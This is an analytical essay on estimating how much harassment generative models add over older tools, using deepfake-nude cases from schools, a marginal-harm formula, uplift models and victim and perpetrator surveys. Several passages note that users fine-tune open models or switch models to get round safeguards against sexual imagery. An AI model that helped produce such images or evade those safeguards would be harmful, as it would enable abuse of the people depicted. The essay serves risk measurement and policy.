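# Estimating the marginal harm of generative models over existing harassment tools

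## What marginal harm means

The marginal harm of a technology is the harm that occurs with the technology available minus the harm that would have occurred without it. People use generative models (AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request) for harassment, which means repeated or serious abuse aimed at a particular person. But people also harassed one another with text messages, photo editors and fake accounts long before these models existed. So a count of incidents involving generative models shows how often the models are used in harassment, but not how much harassment they have added.

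In August 2025 girls at a middle school in Thibodaux, Louisiana, heard that boys were passing round nude pictures of them on Snapchat, an app that deletes messages seconds after someone views them. They asked a school counsellor and a sheriff's deputy for help. The adults could not find the pictures, and the principal doubted they existed. Investigators eventually found AI-generated nudes of eight pupils and two adults, Hollingsworth and Brook (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *13-year-old girl attacked a boy*. By then one of the eight pupils had hit a boy on the school bus, and the district had expelled her. Her father later got her into therapy for depression and anxiety. The sheriff's department charged two boys with spreading the images.

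The marginal harm of those pictures depends on what would have happened without an AI tool. Perhaps nothing would have happened, because a convincing fake used to take skill and patience, in which case everything the girls went through because of the pictures is marginal harm. If the maker would have pasted a face onto a body in a photo editor, the marginal harm is the difference in harm between a convincing fake and an obvious one, which could be large, or almost nothing if the point was mockery. If the maker would have spread a sexual rumour, the marginal harm is whatever the picture added to the talk. If a pupil would have leaked a real intimate photograph, the marginal harm of the fake might be zero, or even negative, because a victim cannot disown a real photograph.

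A comment by the parish sheriff, Craig Webre, in Education Week (2025) supports two of these answers. He said that people have been able to alter images "for decades" and that AI lets anyone do it "with little to no training or experience". Without AI, this maker could plausibly have made a crude fake with older photo-editing tools, or made none at all because those tools took more skill.

The girl was out of her school for more than ten weeks because adults at the school disbelieved her and then punished her. Attributing that entire absence to the AI tool assumes that the same school would have handled a rumour or a clumsy edit better.

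### Where generative models enter harassment

In 2023, Sameer Hinduja, a criminologist who co-directs the Cyberbullying Research Center, published one of the early lists of potential harms from generative models. It has eight headings: harassment and cyberbullying (bullying, usually among young people, through phones or the internet), hate speech, deepfakes, catfishing, sextortion, doxing, dogpiling together with false reporting, and identity theft. Hinduja acknowledged that the headings overlap, and sorting the list by what the model produces is easier.

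Fake sexual images are the best-known product of generative models used for harassment. They are a form of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means nude or sexual images of a person, authentic or fake, that somebody makes, shares or threatens to share without consent. Generative models can also produce abusive text in quantity. A program can write and send threats without pause, work in details from the target's own posts, or file hundreds of false complaints to get someone's account closed. Impersonation covers fake profiles and chatbots that court the target under an invented identity. Cloned voices allow a nastier kind of impersonation. Hinduja described harassers who posted synthetic clips of voice actors, including one in which the actor's voice read out his home address and then a string of slurs, apparently to provoke violence against him. Extortion no longer requires a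 real compromising picture. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026), an interview-style study of 43 experts in online safety, includes an example from a child safety worker. A man reported a sextortion attempt that used an AI-generated image of himself. The image was legal in the country that hosted it, and the expert's organisation got it removed only because it broke the platform's own rules.

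Hinduja expected more of all this because abuse by hand takes "at least some time, creativity, and effort", and automation removes that limit. An aggressor who once needed days or weeks to comb through a person's posts could have a dossier in minutes. Much of this was a forecast at the time. Hinduja said he had not yet seen a news story about dogpiling, where a crowd of people or bots buries someone in hateful replies. Three years later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists defamation, scams, blackmail and psychological abuse among the harms that people have already inflicted with AI-generated fakes, so the worry about kinds of harm was sound. The argument about effort is harder to judge, because reducing the effort adds harassment only where it was holding somebody back, and a boy with a grudge and a group chat already had easy ways to harass someone.

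### Counterfactuals, baselines and uplift

The *counterfactual* is what would have happened if the generative model had not been available. Researchers cannot observe it, so they need a substitute. The UK government's guidance on evaluating public policy, the *Magenta Book* (2026), describes the usual one, a control group that did not receive the intervention. The two groups are either effectively identical because of random allocation, or different in known ways that the analyst can correct for. Researchers cannot randomly assign schools to receive "nudify" apps, so work on harassment has to rely on imperfectly matched groups or weaker evidence.

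Economists who evaluate subsidies face the same difficulty. They call the part of an outcome that would have happened anyway "deadweight" and the rest "additionality". What Works Growth's *Understanding additionality and deadweight* warns that the "do nothing" scenario also involves change. Likewise, if nobody had released an image generator, teenagers would still have acquired more phones, more group chats and better photo editors, so harassment in 2021 is a poor guide to what harassment in 2026 would have looked like without AI.

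A *baseline* is the situation that the analyst chooses to compare with a world that contains the model, and this choice can decide the answer. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which brought the idea of marginal risk into the debate over openly downloadable models, allows for comparison with older technology, closed models or some other reference point. A new image model may add a great deal of harm compared with photo editors alone, but almost nothing compared with all the models already released, since a harasser who is refused by one model can go to another. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparison with existing tools and proprietary models, and notes that most current evaluations still do not do this systematically.

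The second baseline can hide harm that many models cause together. If a hundred developers each compare their model with the other ninety-nine, each can truthfully report a marginal harm near zero, even though the hundred models together have given a schoolboy new ways to harass someone with a yearbook photograph. This baseline is suitable for questions about a single release, while the first is suitable for questions about the technology as a whole. Using an answer to one of these questions in an argument about the other is misleading.

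*Uplift* is how much more a harasser can do, or how much more easily, because of the model. Harm also depends on what people choose to do with that ability. A tool can offer large uplift that hardly anyone uses for abuse, while a small uplift, such as saving a few minutes or requiring slightly less skill, can lead many people to act on impulses they would otherwise have let pass.

Two statistical terms will recur. A *base rate* is how common something is in the whole population, before considering any particular evidence. Kelley and colleagues cite an estimate that about 48% of people worldwide have experienced some form of online hate or harassment. If a study found that half the users of an AI app had been harassed online, that would be almost no evidence that the app raised their risk, because the figure is close to the base rate. *Confounding* is a link between two things that arises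 because a third thing affects both. Suppose that pupils who appear in fake nudes are more often depressed than their classmates. The images may be the cause, but bullies tend to pick on pupils who are already isolated, and isolation is itself depressing, so some of the gap might predate the images. Random allocation would deal with this problem, while matching targeted pupils with similar untargeted ones deals with it only to the extent that the researcher has measured the right characteristics.

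### The formula

Three quantities are enough for a first estimate:

M = A × (k − f)

*A* is the number of AI-involved incidents, meaning harassment in which a generative model made or altered some of the material. *f*, the replacement share, is the share of those incidents that would have happened anyway by other means. *k*, the harm ratio, is the average harm of an AI-involved incident divided by that of a comparable incident without AI. *M* is the marginal harm, where one unit is the harm of a typical incident without AI.

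The formula subtracts total harm in the baseline from total harm with the model available. With the model, A incidents with an average harm of k produce a total harm of A × k. In the baseline, a share f of those incidents still happens by older means. Each of these has a harm of 1 by definition, so the total is A × f. The difference is A × (k − f).

If AI-involved incidents are as harmful as others (k = 1) and all of them would have happened anyway (f = 1), the marginal harm is zero, because harassers have only swapped one tool for another. If they are equally harmful but none would have happened otherwise (k = 1, f = 0), then M = A, and each incident counts in full. The values below are invented and illustrate cases in between, for 100 AI-involved incidents.

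| Situation | k | f | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal harm, 60% would have happened anyway | 1 | 0.6 | 40 |
| AI-involved incidents half as harmful again, 60% would have happened anyway | 1.5 | 0.6 | 90 |
| AI-involved incidents half as harmful again, all would have happened anyway | 1.5 | 1 | 50 |
| AI-involved incidents half as harmful again, none would have happened anyway | 1.5 | 0 | 150 |
| AI-involved incidents half as harmful, 80% would have happened anyway | 0.5 | 0.8 | −30 |

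An AI tool can add harm even if every harasser would have found another way without it, which is a common defence of these tools. In the third row, all of them would have, and the marginal harm is still 50 because the tool made each incident worse. The last row shows the reverse possibility, in which fakes displace something more damaging, such as leaks of real photographs. This may be rare, but ruling it out in advance means assuming part of what the estimate is supposed to measure.

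"Marginal" here means additional, as in economics, so marginal harm can be large or small. In the fourth row, the marginal harm is the entire harm of the incidents, which is more than 100 ordinary incidents would have caused.

The replacement share, f, applies to incidents, and one harasser may account for several. Since harassment is aimed at a particular person, the Louisiana images count as ten incidents, one for each person shown. If their maker would have had the patience to fake a picture of only one girl without an AI tool, f is 0.1, even though this harasser "would have done it anyway". With k at 1, the marginal harm is nine.

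The formula also simplifies by assuming that each replacement does as much harm as a typical incident. If the usual substitute for a fake nude is a rumour that does half as much damage, subtracting all of f makes M too low. An analyst who has evidence of the substitutes' average harm can multiply f by it. With f at 0.6 and substitutes half as harmful, the deduction falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

### What the formula leaves out

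Every term is tied to AI-involved incidents, so anything generative models do to people outside those incidents is missing.

Fear is the most obvious harm that A leaves out. "We're entering a space in which anybody can be victimized", one child safety expert told Kelley and colleagues, adding that a single photo or video online is enough. A girl who takes down her pictures or leaves a group chat because of what happened at another school has lost something, but A does not include her loss, so M is too low.

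Generative models also affect incidents that involve no AI. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, an abuser confronted with an authentic recording can call it a deepfake, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. The same doubt might occasionally help a victim, who can now plausibly deny a real photograph. It can also lead to false accusations, including one on Hinduja's list. His leading example of a deepfake was a Pennsylvania woman accused in 2021 of harassing her daughter's cheerleading rivals with manipulated images, including a video of one girl vaping. Prosecutors then conceded that they could not prove the manipulation, according to The Daily Dot's *Case against 'deepfake mom' falls apart after prosecutors backtrack*, and *Believe it or not* (Kleeman, 2024) reported that the video was not fake. The woman had meanwhile received death threats. An incautious count would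 include the case as an AI-involved incident, but it shows harm from the belief in deepfakes, which the formula does not account for.

Increased workload can also cause this kind of spillover. A child safety expert in the study by Kelley and colleagues said reports sometimes grew by "a couple of hundred percent" a year while resources stagnated. When synthetic material fills the queue, victims of authentic images may wait longer for help.

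Gains to defenders lower M. The experts hoped that generative models would detect abuse in languages for which platforms have no human moderators, spare moderators the worst material, and guide victims through the reporting procedures of several platforms at once. Any such gain would also reduce harm from harassment that doesn't involve generative models, and ignoring it would make M too high. It is unclear how much to subtract, because the participants described most of these benefits as potential ones, some feared that companies would use the technology as an excuse to dismiss human moderators, and four of the study's five authors work for Google, which sells generative models. Until someone measures an actual reduction in harm, the defensible estimate of these gains is a range that includes zero.

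## What harassers could do without generative models

Both *f* and *k* compare AI-involved incidents with a baseline, so an estimate depends on how well the analyst has described that baseline. Besides knowing that people already had photo editors, the analyst has to know who would have used them, how long those people would have kept trying, how convincing the results would have been, and what would have stopped them.

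### Describing the baseline

Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for this. They adapted them from threat modelling, the practice in computer security of writing down who might attack a system and how. Their subject was downloadable, or "open", models, but the steps work for any tool. They applied them to digitally altered intimate images as follows:

1. Identify the threat. Individuals make the images, as do groups that coordinate online, and they target people they know as well as public figures.
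2. Describe the risk that already existed. People had long made fake nudes with photo editors. In the 2010s face-swapping software became popular, and in 2020 researchers credited a bot on the messaging service Telegram with more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the defences that already existed. The software ran on ordinary computers and had spread widely, so the main defence was to take images down. A non-profit service coordinated the removal of known images across platforms.
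4. Look for evidence that the new tool adds risk. Users can fine-tune an open model, which means training it further, to produce sexual images of a particular person. Once somebody shares the result, non-experts find it much easier to use than a photo editor. Developers of closed models, which run on the developer's own servers, can block such requests, but users of open models easily get round the blocks. Several incidents had already harmed real people.
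5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition. Many image models run on a phone or a laptop, so nobody can keep them out of circulation. Sites can still remove models that somebody has tailored for abuse. New laws may achieve little where images travel through anonymous or encrypted channels.
6. State the assumptions. People will go on misusing the models already released, even if future models have strong safeguards, and can move to small or encrypted platforms when large ones act.

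"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concludes that open models pose "considerable marginal risk" for intimate images and that defence looks hard. It judges the marginal risk low for its other example, software that searches for security flaws automatically, because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps, on subjects from phishing to bioweapons, and found six of them incomplete. The exception, a 2023 study of child sexual abuse material, measured its baseline and found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on forums where abusers share it. The 2023 study of intimate images counted tens of millions of visitors to sites that offer fakes and linked their growth to open models, but it did not compare open models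 with closed ones or with photo editors. An incomplete study may still be right, as Kapoor and colleagues say, but it cannot show on its own that the risk has risen.

Kapoor and colleagues' own finding of added risk for intimate images relies on a clear difference in ease of use and on documented victims. That is good evidence of uplift and shows that *A* is above zero, but it gives little information about *f*, because some of those victims might otherwise have faced a cruder fake or another kind of abuse. Kapoor and colleagues called their analysis preliminary, and an analyst who wants a number has to go further. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do so. It first estimates every step of a scenario as it would run without language models, using historical frequencies, past cases and expert reviewers, and then estimates what the models change. This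 order makes it harder to adjust the baseline to suit a conclusion.

The baseline also needs a cutoff date, because the Telegram bot already used machine learning, though of a simpler kind than today's models. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025), people could make realistic fakes before 2022, but the tools required skill and time, handled unusual requests poorly and gave uneven results. New image models removed most of these obstacles in 2022, and within months a yearbook picture could be enough to target someone. An analyst can defensibly count the 2020 bot as either an old tool or generative AI, but must state which, because counting it as an old tool lowers the estimate of marginal harm.

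### Routes of uplift

A model can add harm by giving harassers better results, which raises *k*. It can also let them attack more often, let them reach new targets, or draw in people who would otherwise have done nothing. Each of these adds incidents that would not have happened without the model, which raises *A* and lowers *f*.

The 43 experts in the study by Kelley and colleagues described all of these. The researchers held one six-hour workshop for each of five fields between March 2024 and January 2025, so a single group of about nine people covered hate and harassment.

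Participants' examples of better results were polished messages tailored to one person and abuse in languages the attacker does not speak. A harassment expert, discussing volume, said that generating content was "so much cheaper than renting a troll farm". Platforms find known images of child abuse by matching them against a shared list of digital fingerprints, which works because the same pictures keep circulating. Large numbers of newly generated pictures can defeat this defence because they are not on the list.

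The harassment group had noticed targets shifting from celebrities to teachers and pupils. Participants also worried about new perpetrators, such as teenagers with "nudify" apps. A scams expert gave the clearest account of how people might start offending. The expert imagined that people who had never committed fraud would notice how easy it had become and wonder why they shouldn't try it. This argument is probably stronger for harassment, because a fraudster still has to collect the money, while a schoolboy with a fake picture only has to post it in a group chat.

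The election specialists thought generative AI might have only a modest effect in their field, because the internet already held more false political material than anyone could moderate. Extra volume may also add little harm in some kinds of harassment. A politician who gets 500 abusive messages a day may not suffer ten times as much from 5,000, whereas a single fake nude can harm a girl whom nobody had targeted before. If so, new targets and new perpetrators add more harm per incident than extra volume does.

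The experts expected the technology to help defenders too, but the harassment group thought existing defences had already failed. It hoped the extra abuse would force platforms to invest more. When defences are weak to begin with, new attacks meet little resistance at first, and any improvement comes later.

All of this is testimony from people who deal with abuse for a living. It is good evidence that each route exists but weak evidence of how much each one adds, because these people see the cases that somebody reports, they met in Google's offices, and the study did not set out to count incidents.

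### How effort limits harassment

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, offer a way to put numbers on the effect of lower effort. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system stays below some level. Theirs includes a model with two main parts. The *time-cost curve*, p(t), gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it. The *willingness-to-pay distribution*, w(t), describes how much time attackers are prepared to spend. The expected harm in a year is then

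R = a × D × ∫ p(t) w(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts and *D* is the average damage from a successful one. The integral is the average chance of success across all attackers, given the time that each will spend. The analyst calculates R with the success curve for a world without the AI system, calculates it again with the curve for a world that has it, and takes the difference as the uplift. Safeguards shift the curve. If getting round them takes an extra half hour, every level of success costs the attacker half an hour more.

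Clymer and colleagues designed their model for large-scale harm caused by amateurs who work at it for more than two weeks. A fake nude can take minutes, so their model needs reworking for harassment. The numbers below are invented and describe 1,000 pupils who, over a year, are angry enough with a classmate to consider faking a nude. An attempt succeeds if other pupils believe the picture is real.

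| Longest time the pupil would spend | Pupils | Success with a photo editor | Success with an AI tool | Added incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 600 | 0% | 50% | 300 |
| 1 hour | 250 | 10% | 90% | 200 |
| 10 hours | 120 | 50% | 100% | 60 |
| 40 hours | 30 | 90% | 100% | 3 |
| All | 1,000 | 112 incidents | 675 incidents | 563 |

More than half of the added incidents come from pupils who would spend five minutes trying. The AI tool adds few incidents among the most determined pupils, because 27 of the 30 would have succeeded with a photo editor. A researcher who studied only the most determined pupils would therefore conclude that the tool makes little difference.

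If a photo editor is the only alternative, 112 of the 675 AI-involved incidents would have happened anyway, so *f* is about 0.17 and, with *k* at 1, the marginal harm is 563. But suppose 400 of the other 563 pupils would have hurt the same classmate about as badly with a rumour or a stream of messages. Then 512 incidents have a replacement, *f* rises to 0.76, and the marginal harm drops to 163. Such substitutes matter less in the original model, because someone who fails to cause a large-scale disaster has few equally harmful alternatives.

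Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of attempts. The table partly avoids this assumption because it includes pupils who would consider making a fake and then give up. It still leaves out anyone who would never have had the idea without an advertisement for an app or a friend's joke about one. If the tool's existence raised the number of pupils who consider making a fake from 1,000 to 1,200, with the same mix of patience, there would be 810 incidents instead of 675. With photo editors again as the only substitute, the marginal harm would be 698 incidents.

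The authors call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that such a safety case is hard to justify where a few requests are enough to do serious harm. In harassment, a few requests usually are enough. Uplift trials, in which volunteers attempt a task with or without a model, could measure the success rates. Nobody has an equally good way to find out how many teenagers would spend five minutes on a cruel idea but not an hour, and the result depends heavily on that number.

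### How good a fake has to be

How well photo editors served harassers depends on how convincing a fake had to be, and a crude one may have been enough. Ciccarelli (2026), in *Tarran's classmates were AirDropping a photo on the school bus*, describes a girl in Victoria, Australia, who was 16 when somebody altered a bikini picture from her Instagram account. The maker edited it badly with ordinary photo editing and misspelt her name across the image. Somebody then sent it to the phones of everyone on a school bus. When the girl found a copy, she was relieved because she thought it was too crude for anyone to believe. But classmates began to treat it as real, and one boy told her how unfortunate it was "when your nudes get leaked".

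She then faced sexual rumours and strangers' group chats and prank calls until she left school about two years later. She developed stress eczema and stomach pains and saw a psychologist throughout her final year.

If crude fakes are enough, photo editors work far better than the table assumes. Raising their success rates to 10%, 60%, 90% and 100% for the four groups of pupils increases the number of incidents from 112 to 348 and reduces the AI tool's uplift from 563 to 327, though the tool itself is unchanged. In this case a clumsy picture was enough to start the rumours, perhaps because some classmates wanted to believe it or enjoyed pretending to. That also bears on *k*, since estimates often assume that a convincing picture does much more damage than a clumsy one.

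This is a single, unrepresentative case. Journalists hear about the crude fake that spoiled someone's last years at school, not the one that a few people laughed at and deleted. The prank calls had begun at the end of Year 10, and the girl described the picture as the start of the worst period, not its peak, so it is unclear how much of the later bullying the image caused. A realistic fake might have been even worse. But the case does rule out a baseline in which anything short of photorealism is harmless.

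### Choosing between baselines

The example of the invented pupils also shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a developer is about to release the AI tool for anyone to download, but could instead offer it only through its own website, with safeguards that take half an hour to get round. Under the second option, the 600 impatient pupils would give up, but 200 of the 250 who would spend an hour would succeed, as would all 150 of the others, for a total of 350 incidents.

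| Baseline | Question it answers | Incidents in the baseline | Incidents the open release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generative AI | How much has the technology added? | 112 | 563 |
| The same model with restricted access | How much does the developer add by letting anyone download it? | 350 | 325 |
| All models already released, one of them just as easy to use | How much does one more model add? | 675 | 0 |

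The same release adds 563 incidents, 325 or none, depending on the comparison. A legislator deciding whether schools need more money to deal with fakes should use the comparison with no generative AI. A developer deciding how to release a model needs the restricted-access comparison, and probably the one with existing models too.

The comparison with restricted access should account for how much abuse the restricted service actually prevents. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, since users sometimes break their safeguards, and Kamachee and colleagues point out that one large developer deliberately allowed its closed service to produce sexual video. A harassment expert also told Kelley and colleagues that people were moving to open models as commercial chatbots added safeguards. If an easy-to-use open model is already available, the half-hour obstacle stops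 hardly anyone, and restricting access to the new model achieves little.

Companies do not agree on which baseline to use when estimating how much risk a model adds. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, lists possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date and the company's own previous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes modern AI at all. A company's claim that its model adds little risk is therefore hard to interpret unless the company names its baseline.

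### Total risk can rise by small steps

If developers compare each model only with the last, total risk can grow without any single comparison showing it. Suppose each release leads to 3% more incidents than the one before, a difference too small for most evaluations to detect. After 20 releases there would be 81% more incidents, although every developer had truthfully reported a negligible increase. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call it a slippery slope. They consider this practice especially bad policy for open models, because a developer can withdraw a closed model but not one that people have already downloaded.

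Ziosi and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. Under that rule, comparing new systems with existing ones lets risk stay level or fall. Risk rises when regulators or companies tolerate a small increase each time and then use the new level as the baseline for the next comparison.

A developer controls only its own release. If a boy can already choose between ten apps that produce fake nudes, a developer who declines to publish an eleventh does not protect his classmates, and a developer who publishes it does not cause the effects of the other ten. This reasoning is right about causes but troublesome as a rule for deciding what to do. GovAI found that some companies' safety frameworks allow them to weaken their own safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker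 ones. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also counted the models they expect from competitors, each might behave recklessly because it assumes the others will.

The reply is also misleading because the marginal contributions of individual tools can add up to much less than their combined effect. In a discussion of *marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong forum post that attacks the concept as a licence for unacceptable risks, one participant reasoned that with three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. Another disagreed and gave an example with three developers and independent probabilities of 80%. To apply the same numbers to harassment, suppose that each of three tools independently gives a pupil an 80% chance of making a usable fake, and that the pupil would have no chance without them.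 The chance is 99.2% with all three tools and 96% with two, so the marginal contribution of each tool is 3.2 percentage points. The three contributions total 9.6 points, although together the tools raise the pupil's chance by 99.2 points.

The remedy is to publish two comparisons, one with current models and one with a fixed point, such as the tools available in 2021. Both should report numbers of incidents as well as percentages because, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

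Kamachee and colleagues studied whether one developer's choices matter when other open video models are available. They searched online forums for the names of ten popular families of these models. Two families accounted for 86% of the results on forums for sexual AI content, compared with 40% on general AI forums. If abusers could switch freely between models, we would expect a more even spread. The concentration suggests that a few developers have a large influence, though the researchers measured sexual content of all kinds and had to assume that non-consensual content follows the same pattern.

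The most striking comparison is between two generations of an image model from one company, which filtered sexual images out of the later generation's training data. On a large site for sharing models and pictures, searches for three sexual terms returned at least 179,345 images from the earlier generation and 128 from the later one. Filtering evidently made the later generation almost useless for making sexual images, so its own marginal harm was close to zero. But people could still use the earlier generation, and the search results suggest that they did. Filtering the earlier generation's training data would probably have prevented much more harm than filtering the later generation's did.

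Kamachee and colleagues write that video models were reaching a similar stage in 2025 and that their developers disclosed little about safeguards. None of the ten developers reported testing how its model behaved after users retrained it to produce sexual content. Retrained versions account for much of the abuse, so a comparison made at release can miss most of the eventual harm. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* similarly warns about changes users make after release.

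Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards are still useful once one unguarded model is in circulation. They cite research on digital piracy, in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%, even though anyone who looked harder could still find the copies. Many people who make fake nudes are minors, who may give up just as easily. In the invented example, half an hour of extra work likewise prevented 325 of the 675 incidents. The comparison with piracy is imperfect because people who gave up on pirated films bought legal ones, while a pupil who gives up on a fake nude may start a rumour instead. The fall in the number of fakes would then overstate the fall in harm.

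## Counting incidents in surveys and official reports

The two main ways to estimate *A*, the number of AI-involved incidents, are to survey a sample of people about what has happened to them or what they have done to others, and to count the reports that victims and companies file. Both methods are older than generative models, and their results can vary widely. For example, published estimates of the share of American adolescents who have experienced cyberbullying range from 3% to 72%.

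Studies of cyberbullying survey teenagers with fairly similar lives, but they use different definitions, cover different periods, require different amounts of repetition and recruit different samples. The invented numbers below describe a single group of 1,000 pupils who answer every question truthfully.

| Question | Pupils who answer yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone ever been nasty to you online? | 600 | 60% |
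| Has it happened in the past year? | 300 | 30% |
| Has it happened in the past 30 days? | 100 | 10% |
| Has it happened more than once in the past 30 days? | 40 | 4% |
| Has it happened more than once in the past 30 days and made you afraid to go to school? | 20 | 2% |

Sampling can widen the range of estimates further. A researcher who recruits through a website for bullied teenagers will find more victims than one who selects schools at random.

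Many definitions of cyberbullying require repeated acts, which excludes the occasional rude message. This requirement fits fake images poorly. Posting one fake nude may do more damage than sending twenty insults, and if forty classmates forward the picture, it is unclear whether the girl it depicts has suffered one act or forty-one. A survey for estimating *A* should count a single fake nude, because it is serious enough on its own, but not a single insult.

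Definitions matter just as much in research on adults. Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, compare two earlier results for image-based sexual abuse, a category that includes both real photographs and fakes. A survey in Australia, New Zealand and the UK counted taking, sharing and threatening to share images, and about one in three respondents had experienced at least one of these. A US study counted only sharing and found one in twelve. The gap may be even wider within a single survey. *Traces of Abuse* (2026) cites a survey of 16,000 people in which 22.6% had experienced any form of image-based sexual abuse. The survey's size and lead author suggest that it is the same one in which Umbach and colleagues found that 2.2% were victims of deepfake pornography.

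### Recent surveys of AI-generated sexual images

In November 2026 Nicola Henry of RMIT University and her colleagues published a survey of more than 7,200 adults in Australia, the UK and the US. They counted a person as a victim if somebody had used AI to create or alter an intimate image of them without consent, had shared such an image, or had threatened to release one. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% of respondents had experienced at least one of these since turning 18. The rate was 10.2% among men and 3.8% among women. Australia had the highest rate, 7.7%.

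Rebecca Umbach and others published a companion paper on perpetrators earlier in 2026. Hedrih (2026) describes its design in *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke*. The researchers recruited 7,231 adults, about 2,400 in each of the same countries, from the online panels of the market research company Sago. They asked respondents how many times since turning 18 they had "posted, sent, or shown a fake or digitally altered nude/sexual ..." of another adult without permission.

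Of the respondents, 3.2% had created, shared or threatened to share AI-generated sexual images. Another 1.4% had done so with images altered by other means, and 0.5% were unsure whether AI was involved. A further 0.3% had threatened to share altered images that did not exist. If these groups do not overlap, people who used AI make up 63% to 73% of those who admitted abuse with an altered image, depending on how many of the unsure respondents used AI.

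The rates for individual countries are 6.1% for the UK, 3.5% for Australia and 2.6% for the US. Their simple average is 4.1%, but the headline figure is 3.2%, probably because it is weighted by population. Umbach and colleagues weighted the combined figures in their ten-country survey this way. Doing the same here gives about 3.2%, because nearly four in five adults in the three countries live in the US. The headline figure therefore mostly reflects the US rate, and a British regulator who used it would understate the British rate by almost half.

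The two papers rank the countries differently. British respondents were the most likely to admit this abuse, and Australians were the most likely to report suffering it. Images cross borders, so the rankings need not match, but people may also be more candid in some countries than in others. Reported victims outnumber admitted perpetrators by more than two to one, which is plausible because one perpetrator can target several people and admitting to abuse is harder than reporting it. For the same reasons, neither figure is much use for checking the other.

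### Whom the surveys miss

Both papers cover only what happened after respondents turned 18, and the question about sharing covers only images of adults. Eight of the ten people in the Louisiana images were pupils, so even a perfect survey of this kind would miss those eight incidents. Estimating *A* for schools requires a survey of teenagers.

Surveys of victims also miss people who never learn that a fake exists. Umbach and colleagues suggest that this may be more common with fakes than with real photographs, because somebody may make a fake for private sexual use or to practise a technical skill, and may share it only in a closed online group. A victim who never finds out feels no distress but can still lose a job or a friend, so these incidents count towards *A* even if their average harm is lower.

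Panel surveys are also unlikely to reach famous women. Umbach and colleagues cite an estimate that 96% of deepfake videos online are sexualised images of actresses and female musicians. Döring and Le (2026), who study how people discuss deepfake pornography online, point to another group, the pornography performers whose bodies are shown with someone else's face. These performers have a real grievance, but the abuse is usually not aimed at them, so an estimate of harassment can leave them out if the analyst says so.

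Respondents who know about an image may not know how it was made. *'It's still abuse'* (Henry, Beard and Given, 2026) surveyed 7,231 adults in the same three countries and found that they had little familiarity with the technology. The Australian girl whose picture went round a school bus was the victim of ordinary photo editing, but a victim of a similar edit today might well blame AI. Threats are even harder to classify, because a person threatened with the release of a fake nude usually cannot tell whether the fake exists. Some people threatened with non-existent images may therefore appear in the victim survey as victims of AI.

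Google funded this research, and RMIT University's project page, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, lists Google's trust and safety researchers as collaborators. Although Google has an interest in low numbers, the reported numbers are not low. Its funding is therefore a better reason to want an independent replication than to dismiss the results.

### Measuring change

A single survey cannot show whether abuse is rising. The obvious comparison is the ten-country survey by Umbach and colleagues, which the polling company YouGov conducted in May and June 2023.

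| | Ten countries, 2023 | Three countries, published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 16,693 | about 7,200 |
| Source of respondents | YouGov panels | Sago panels |
| Material counted | Deepfake videos | AI-generated photos and videos |
| Victims, all countries | 2.2% | 7% |
| Victims, Australia | 3.7% | 7.7% |
| Perpetrators, all countries | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| Perpetrators, Australia | 2.4% | 3.5% |
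| Perpetrators, US | 2.6% | 2.6% |

The two surveys covered different sets of countries, so they do not show that victimisation tripled. In Australia, which took part in both, the victimisation rate roughly doubled and the perpetration rate rose by less than half. In the US, the share of people who admitted this abuse did not change.

The material counted also differs. In 2023 the researchers asked whether a respondent had experience of digitally altered images, then whether the material included a video, and then whether the video was a deepfake. They counted only people who answered yes to all three questions. This excluded anyone whose classmate or colleague had made only a still picture of them with a "nudify" app, as well as people who were unsure whether a video was a deepfake and victims who wrongly thought it was not. Since still pictures are easier to make than videos, some of the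 apparent growth must come from counting them.

The time between the surveys is uncertain. RMIT University dates the project to 2024, so respondents may have answered well before the papers appeared. If they did, the results miss much of what happened as image tools improved in 2025 and 2026.

The design also limits what a repeat survey can show, because both surveys asked about everything since the respondent's eighteenth birthday. Someone who became a victim in 2022 still answers yes in 2026, so the figure can keep rising after the abuse has begun to fall. To measure change, researchers would need to ask similar samples the same question every year, with the same wording, and limit it to the past 12 months. They would also need to ask about abuse without AI in the same terms. If fakes rose by three points while leaks of real photographs fell by two, a survey of fakes alone would overstate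 the overall increase in abuse.

### False positives

Some survey respondents who have never been victims will say that they have. They may misread the question, click at random to finish sooner, or say yes as a joke. When an experience is rare, even a few such answers can outnumber the true ones.

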